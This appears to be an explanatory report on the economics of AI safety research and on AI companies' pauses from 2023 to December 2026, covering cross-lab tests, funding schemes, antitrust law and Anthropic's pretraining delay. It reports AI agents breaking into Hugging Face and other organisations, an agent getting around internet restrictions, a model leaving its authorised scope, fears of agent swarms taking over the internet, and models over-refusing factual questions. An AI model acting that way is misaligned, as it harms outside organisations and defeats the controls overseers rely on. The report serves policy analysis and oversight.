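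In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They relaxed some of the safeguards to see how the models behaved without them, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did well. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced false statements but also made the models less useful.

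Such tests can reveal problems that a developer's own staff have missed, since they may share the same blind spots. Each side also has a selective incentive to take part, because only a participant gets the other's help and a chance to examine its closest rival. But both companies had already released the models, so neither risked having to cancel a launch. The companies could evidently cooperate on safety while fighting over products, since around the same time Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models, accusing it of breaking the terms of use.

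By September 2026 OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Bloomberg (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Lehane compared the work to aviation, where competitors have long cooperated to improve safety standards, and said that collective safety mattered more than first obtaining an exemption from antitrust law. But he was speaking for a company that was lobbying lawmakers at the time. The report shows that the companies were willing to cooperate, but it gives no budget or results, so it doesn't show how much any of them contributed.

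### Why a company publishes its safety work

Once a company has paid for a piece of research, publishing it has little downside apart from any advantage it gives to rivals. A company may therefore share results readily and still spend too little on producing them. A long list of publications is better evidence that a company is willing to share than that it has made a large sacrifice.

Reputation is one motive for safety research, since customers and governments may trust a developer more if its research is good. Anthropic has presented itself as a safety-first company. But a company gains more from publishing an impressive discovery than from warning people about its own product. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's stock market prospectus warns that AI could pose existential risks. But Mowshowitz argues that the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness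 to bear real costs for safety, so that Anthropic will look like a normal company to investors.

Publishing also helps with recruitment. Many researchers want credit for their work, and some will join a developer only if they believe it takes safety seriously. Few people can do this research, so a company might recover the whole cost of a safety team by attracting better staff. It would then have a reason to fund research that interests talented people, even if other research would reduce the risk more.

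A developer can also use publications to influence regulation. If it publishes a test that later becomes a legal requirement, its own models probably already pass, while rivals have to catch up. The public still benefits if the test is good, but a regulator should ask whether it measures the greatest dangers or just those the developer handles well.

Publishing may also protect the company itself. Suppose a published method lowers the chance that some rival causes a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and that such a disaster would cost the publisher $200 billion through new restrictions and lost trust. Publishing has an expected value of $200 million to the company, so it should publish unless the method gives rivals an advantage worth more than that. This motive is weaker for smaller accidents, because the publisher might gain customers from them.

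Some companies may also contribute because their owners or directors care about the result. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. This gives its directors legal freedom to pay for research that helps everyone. But the requirement does not set an amount, so spending still depends on who controls the company and what they want.

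### Whether safety research also speeds up AI

Safety research can backfire by helping companies build more capable models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as a way to make AI follow people's intentions, and it later helped turn language models into popular products. Revenue from those products helped pay for larger models.

The objection is serious because companies are most likely to fund safety research that also improves their products, so the best-funded safety research may be the kind that speeds up AI the most. If so, spending more on it would do less good than the amount spent suggests, and might do harm.

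The usual reply is that faster progress is a harm to weigh against the benefit. Suppose other safety work would remove 2% of the remaining risk each month until a dangerous system arrives. A new method that removes 10% of the risk but brings the system forward by three months is still worth having, because the lost months of other work would have removed only about 6%. If the method brought the system forward by six months, the lost work would have removed about 11%, and the method would do slightly more harm than good.

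Given these numbers, the type of research also matters. Better security for a model's files or better tests for dangerous abilities probably do little to speed up development, while methods that make AI follow instructions more reliably may speed it up a great deal. Companies would have discovered some of these methods anyway, because customers want them, so safety researchers brought those forward only slightly. The objection is therefore a good reason to be selective, and to be more suspicious of projects that a company's product team would gladly fund, but it doesn't show that safety research as a whole does harm.

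### Ways to pay for the missing research

Public grants are the standard remedy for spillovers, because a government can take into account the benefit to everyone. Fox proposes a Global Alignment Fund for 11 countries that had created or promised national AI safety institutes. He calculates that 1% of their governments' research spending would raise the world total almost tenfold. Countries without frontier developers might join in exchange for access to advanced models.

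Grants do the most good where companies would not have paid for the work themselves. In Tsoy's model, each agency cuts its own safety work as the provider does more, until the agency does none. Similarly, a government that pays for better chatbot filters could save companies money without making anyone safer. Grants are better spent on the areas that Delaney and colleagues found neglected. Besides money, some of this work requires access to the newest models, which only the developers can give outside researchers.

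Tsoy considers a subsidy for the model provider. The government could fund part of it by taxing the companies that benefit, so that they jointly pay for work that none of them wants to buy alone. Minimum safety standards would also raise investment in the model without using public money, but very strict standards could make companies delay adopting AI or drive the provider out of the market.

Companies could instead pool their research voluntarily. In the earlier example, five developers could each pay $20 million towards the $100 million method and receive a benefit worth $40 million. If one refused, the other four would still gain by paying $25 million each, and if two refused, the other three would still gain by paying about $33 million each. Two developers could therefore use the method without paying, and each would prefer to be one of those two. The Frontier Model Forum's small fund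 is consistent with this difficulty, although its members may have had other priorities.

Compulsory insurance would prevent developers from opting out. Trout thinks the jointly owned insurer he proposes would support work on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, tests for dangerous abilities and possibly interpretability. Unlike a developer, an insurer doesn't have to choose between safety and a more capable product. But speculative research would still need public grants, because insurers are unlikely to fund it.

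A government could also require companies to devote more computing power to safety. Gan asks whether companies should take that computing power from customers or from capability research, and compares several ways of dividing it. The table uses the earlier scenario in which racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under each of the three alternatives, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of AI services.

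| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up computing power | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Capability research gives it up | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Customers give it up, mostly early | 50% | over 33% at first, then falling | the rest | 51% |

In the third row, capability research is the better source of resources for safety because Gan assumes that customers could not use the computing power it frees when development ends. If they could use it all, they would lose more from a delay in finishing development, and the resources should come from them instead. In both cases, early spending achieves more because knowledge gained at the start reduces all the later risk. The schedule in the last row would reduce a full-speed risk of 25% to 14%.

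Gan's calculation describes one company that obeys a regulator, so it is weak evidence of what competing companies would do voluntarily. The rule would also be hard to enforce. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it is much harder to distinguish safety research from capability research. A company that had to devote 15% of its computing power to safety could meet part of the requirement by relabelling work it already does to improve its products.

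## Attempts by AI companies to slow down, 2023 to December 2026

A company can publish safety research and keep selling its products, but if it delays a model, it loses revenue and its rivals can use the time to get ahead. In 2023 thousands of people signed a letter asking all the leading developers to pause, and none did that year. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, at first because their own models had broken into other organisations' computers.

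### The open letter of 2023

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key developers, and that governments should impose one if the companies could not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

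No leading company announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI might therefore have given up little by agreeing to pause, but it would have had to trust Google to stop too, and nobody had a way to check that Google had done so.

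Most of the signatories did not run AI companies, so they were asking others to make the sacrifice. The biologists who signed the Berg letter, by contrast, had promised to postpone their own experiments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. This is a reasonable objection where alignment research is concerned. But the essay also welcomes a slower pace partly because it would give society more time to deliberate, and governments could have used more time in 2023 too.

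### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise required no sacrifice until a model reached that point, and it mostly did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic itself judged whether its safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. But the promises soon began to weaken. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

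Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Chris Painter of the model-testing group METR worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

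Anthropic's argument is sound if the danger comes mainly from the most advanced system. But the new condition also excuses a company from pausing when competition is closest, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If two equally advanced companies each promise to pause only when they are well ahead, neither will have to pause, even if both would prefer to stop together. A promise to pause as long as close rivals do the same would suit an assurance game better, but each company would need a way to check on the others.

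### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests or training. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by stopping some of their work:

| Company | What it stopped | What had happened |
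|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests; riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent in training had got around internet restrictions |
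| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope |

Each of these pauses had a self-interested reason behind it. A company whose agents break into other firms' computers risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and it cannot easily sell a model that ignores instructions. OpenAI also had to find out what its agents had been doing before it could safely run them again.

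The pauses still protected other people, and some arithmetic can help separate the selfish motive from the unselfish one. Suppose a pause costs a company $3 billion, lowers its own expected losses by $2 billion and lowers everyone else's by $5 billion. The company then sacrifices $1 billion, and a purely selfish company would not have paused for so long. If the pause instead lowered its own expected losses by $4 billion, the company would gain $1 billion, and the benefit to everyone else would be a side effect.

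In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That phrase corresponds to the $3 billion cost in the example, but it doesn't show how much of it OpenAI got back. OpenAI seems to have got back a good deal, since both its training pauses followed failures to contain its own agents.

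None of these pauses depended on what rivals did. Outside investigators examined the Hugging Face attack, but the public has little evidence beyond the companies' own statements of how much work they stopped. No company's pause clearly led another to pause. Anthropic stopped some of its work in the same month as OpenAI, but it had its own incidents to handle. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. No pause at Google became public.

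### Amodei's September essay

In July, people working at AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked for something broader than these responses to accidents. Signing it was a much smaller sacrifice than Jacob Coxon's resignation, but it gave their employers evidence that staff would support a slower pace. Amodei adopted the letter's phrase in the essay he published on 12 September.

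He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and he thought development could become too fast for people to understand and control the results. The Hugging Face attack also persuaded him that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

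Amodei proposed three steps, and only the first did not depend on other parties:

- each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments;
- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no similar promise at the time. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's delay of its own model. He apparently thought each company could decide for itself when to hold back.

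Altman's promise is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer copying another's step, and the step was a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Even so, neither company seems to have carried it out in full. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything employees can see, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

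METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, measured by their ability to do well-specified tasks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Evaluators can tell rivals and governments whether a company is slowing down, which makes an agreement easier to trust, but they can't force the company to slow down.

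### What antitrust law allows

Amodei's second step could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts normally condemn an agreement to limit output without considering its benefits. Courts do not accept safety as an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. If AI companies agreed to postpone their next models by six weeks, customers could claim that they had restricted supply and sue for three times their losses.

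The law leaves companies several other options. One company may slow down alone, and another may follow its public example as long as the two have no agreement. Companies may lobby together for a law that slows them all. Courts also treat joint safety standards more leniently than joint limits on output, weighing the benefits of the standards against any harm to competition.

Amodei thinks governments may need to take part in the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. The case for an exemption is strongest if the companies are in an assurance game, because then talking may be enough for them to trust one another. Fear of a lawsuit may also keep companies from having conversations that are legal.

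Opponents can reply that an exemption would let a few very rich companies act as a cartel. They could spend less on training, keep selling their existing models at high prices and call the delay a safety measure. A regulator would struggle to tell whether a delay was meant to improve safety or raise profits. Much useful cooperation needs no exemption, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already working together on safety in September without one.

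A narrow exemption would avoid some of this danger. It could cover only thresholds and delays approved by a public agency, and exclude prices and customers. The US Defense Production Act is a precedent, since it gives competitors a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out government-sponsored voluntary agreements. But an exemption would not give companies a reason to keep their agreements. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they also need a penalty for cheating, which a law limiting every company's speed would provide without any exemption.

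### The Standards Authority and the White House Accord

In late September The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body (summarised in Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The body would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American stockbrokers, and the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

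The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without such an order, the new authority would lack the government backing that FINRA and INPO have. The reports did not say how it would punish a member that broke its rules, or what it could do about a developer that refused to join.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. On 3 December officials met representatives of the signatories, which were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX. CNA (2026) gives the deadlines they set:

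| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for stopping models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place; aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

The accord includes Meta and SpaceX, which were not among the companies reported to be planning the Standards Authority, and its shared deadlines make it easier to notice who is late. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and none of the steps due by the end of January requires anyone to slow down.

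### Anthropic postpones its next model

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The delay did not depend on rivals doing the same.

Some news reports described this as a pause in releasing models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. But the essay's announcement of the delay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), mentions only pretraining. A company that postpones pretraining can keep selling its existing models, so most of the cost comes later, when the next model is late.

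Smaller-scale internal research also continued and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to a note to the essay reported in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Amodei's stated reason was that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. He denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes the work the company was doing:

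- building restricted computing clusters that make it harder to steal its most sensitive models;
- fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems;
- replacing outside software with its own;
- improving its training data and training environments so that models behave better;
- checking whether important new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. The second group is about a sixth the size of the field's technical staff as counted in September 2025, though many in the group may work on security rather than alignment. Anthropic was therefore contributing staff as well as slowing down, which matters because a delay makes a model safer only if someone uses the time to work on safety.

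Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on more capable AI. Amodei wants a law that would set this waiting period at perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. If a company finished such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of this research about 12% of the time, and a 90-day wait about 75% of the time.

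### How much Anthropic gave up

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model of three competing companies, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. At that rate, a six-week delay would reduce one company's chance of winning from 33% to about 31%. If winning were worth $1 trillion, that would lower the company's expected winnings by about $23 billion.

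The six-week delay gives safety researchers some extra time, but it looks small next to METR's estimate of the company's speed. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it was a year ago, it could lose six weeks of the next year entirely and still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in the earlier year.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that a reputation for caution would bring in customers. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports another possible cause, rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours and some experts doubted them, but they could have raised the share price whatever Amodei announced.

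### Whether the delay was a contribution to a shared good

Amodei's denial sets this delay apart from those of August and September, when the companies were dealing with particular failures. Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations earlier in the year, and in September Amodei had cited such incidents as a reason for everyone to slow down. They were part of the context for this delay, but they did not force Anthropic to postpone a training run that had not yet begun.

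Anthropic had other reasons of its own. Its models are its most valuable property, and Mathur reports that it also wants to protect its algorithmic secrets, so it would have paid for much of the security work anyway. It also had critics to answer. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared it was not a safe laboratory, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Anthropic depends on researchers who care about safety, so it had a commercial reason to keep their respect.

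These motives probably explain part of the delay, but they explain the security work better than the decision to hold up training for it. Other developers also risk theft, but none is known to have postponed a flagship model for that reason unless an incident prompted it. The delay also went beyond what Anthropic's February policy seemed to require, since Amodei wrote that the leading companies are rarely far apart. It was probably a real contribution, though a smaller one than the full six weeks would suggest.

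Outsiders will find the delay easier to check than its motives. Training a flagship model occupies a huge number of chips for weeks, so evaluators inside the company should notice if it starts early. They would find it harder to judge whether the "smaller-scale" research is really small, or whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November anyway. Anthropic itself will decide in January whether it has made enough progress.

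### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI published the Altman–Brockman statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. The company pointed to its September pause rather than announcing a matching delay, and no other rival was known to have announced one by 3 December. OpenAI also proposed two principles. The first was that developers should limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second was that they should have to show sufficient safeguards before moving past each level of capability.

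OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company in an assurance game would have this problem, but a company that wanted to keep racing could make the same complaint. OpenAI did not promise in its statement to slow down if Anthropic did.

OpenAI said it would publish the progress of its models' perplexity, even though competitors could learn from it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. The company calls it its closest approximation of a "model IQ" and suggests using it with other tests to set the thresholds.

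Perplexity is a poor basis for comparing companies unless they all measure it the same way. If one company's model gives each piece of a text a probability of one in four, it scores 4. A second company's model that predicts the text equally well, but cuts it into pieces half as long, would give each piece a probability of one in two and score 2. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. They could solve this by agreeing on a common test, but even a perfect measure of prediction would not show whether a model was likely to deceive people or break out of a test.

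The two companies also differ over who should enforce the rules. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests and resident evaluators, and let a regulator block dangerous training runs and releases. OpenAI does not say in its statement what government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the standards.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why he expects rivals to follow voluntary steps at least some of the time. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these conversations, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This makes talent a selective incentive for safety, although the evidence is Amodei's account of his own company. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates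 name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The mechanism also seems more likely to spread cheap practices than expensive ones, since the chance to hire a few good researchers may justify admitting evaluators but not delaying a company's main product.

### Whether slowing down protects the leading companies

Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to hold back its competitors. According to UA.News, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, in 2025 called the company's warnings a strategy of regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to write the industry's rules for its own benefit. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026, giving critics another argument. Semafor reported that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including its provisions on whether federal rules would override state laws.

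Rules can favour large companies. If audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its annual revenue on them, based on its revenue rate in the first half of 2026, while a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. A leading company might also welcome a slowdown that let it earn more from its existing models before it had to pay for new ones.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas politicians are debating AI rules in the open and much of the public distrusts the industry. That makes capture less likely but still possible, because the technical details could be left to specialists who mostly come from the companies.

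Whether rules protect the leading companies depends on what they restrict. A limit on the most capable models would be a poor way to protect the leaders, because it holds them back first and lets smaller companies catch up. A costly licence for every developer would protect the leaders by holding back smaller companies. Some of Amodei's other positions are also hard to explain as self-interest. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Lawmakers can further reduce the risk of favouring the leaders by applying the rules only above a high level of capability or spending, and by having people who do not work for the developers set the thresholds.

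### Competition with China

Many opponents of a slowdown argue that if American companies wait, Chinese ones will overtake them. Amodei partly agrees. He rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

Amodei responds to the argument about China by saying that the United States has a large enough lead to be somewhat cautious. He says it can protect that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips while also seeking an agreement. The two governments have already taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But a treaty limiting the speed of AI development would have to deal with secret cheating, which Amodei accepts is a serious problem.

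The lead is large enough for the present delay but not for all he hopes to achieve. He puts it at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so six weeks uses up 12% to 23% of it if China keeps its pace. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. American companies could not wait that long alone and stay ahead unless chip controls slowed China by a similar amount or China agreed to slow down too.

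Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is more secure than Amodei does, and doubts that China would advance the frontier quickly if it caught up. That is plausible if Chinese developers rely heavily on following American work, since they would have less to follow if American developers slowed down. But a government that expected to win the race could still decide to spend much more on it.

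Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Competition with China is a reason not to stop alone, but it would not apply if China paused too. Amodei's other two reasons would still apply, so he might refuse even then. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this in time.
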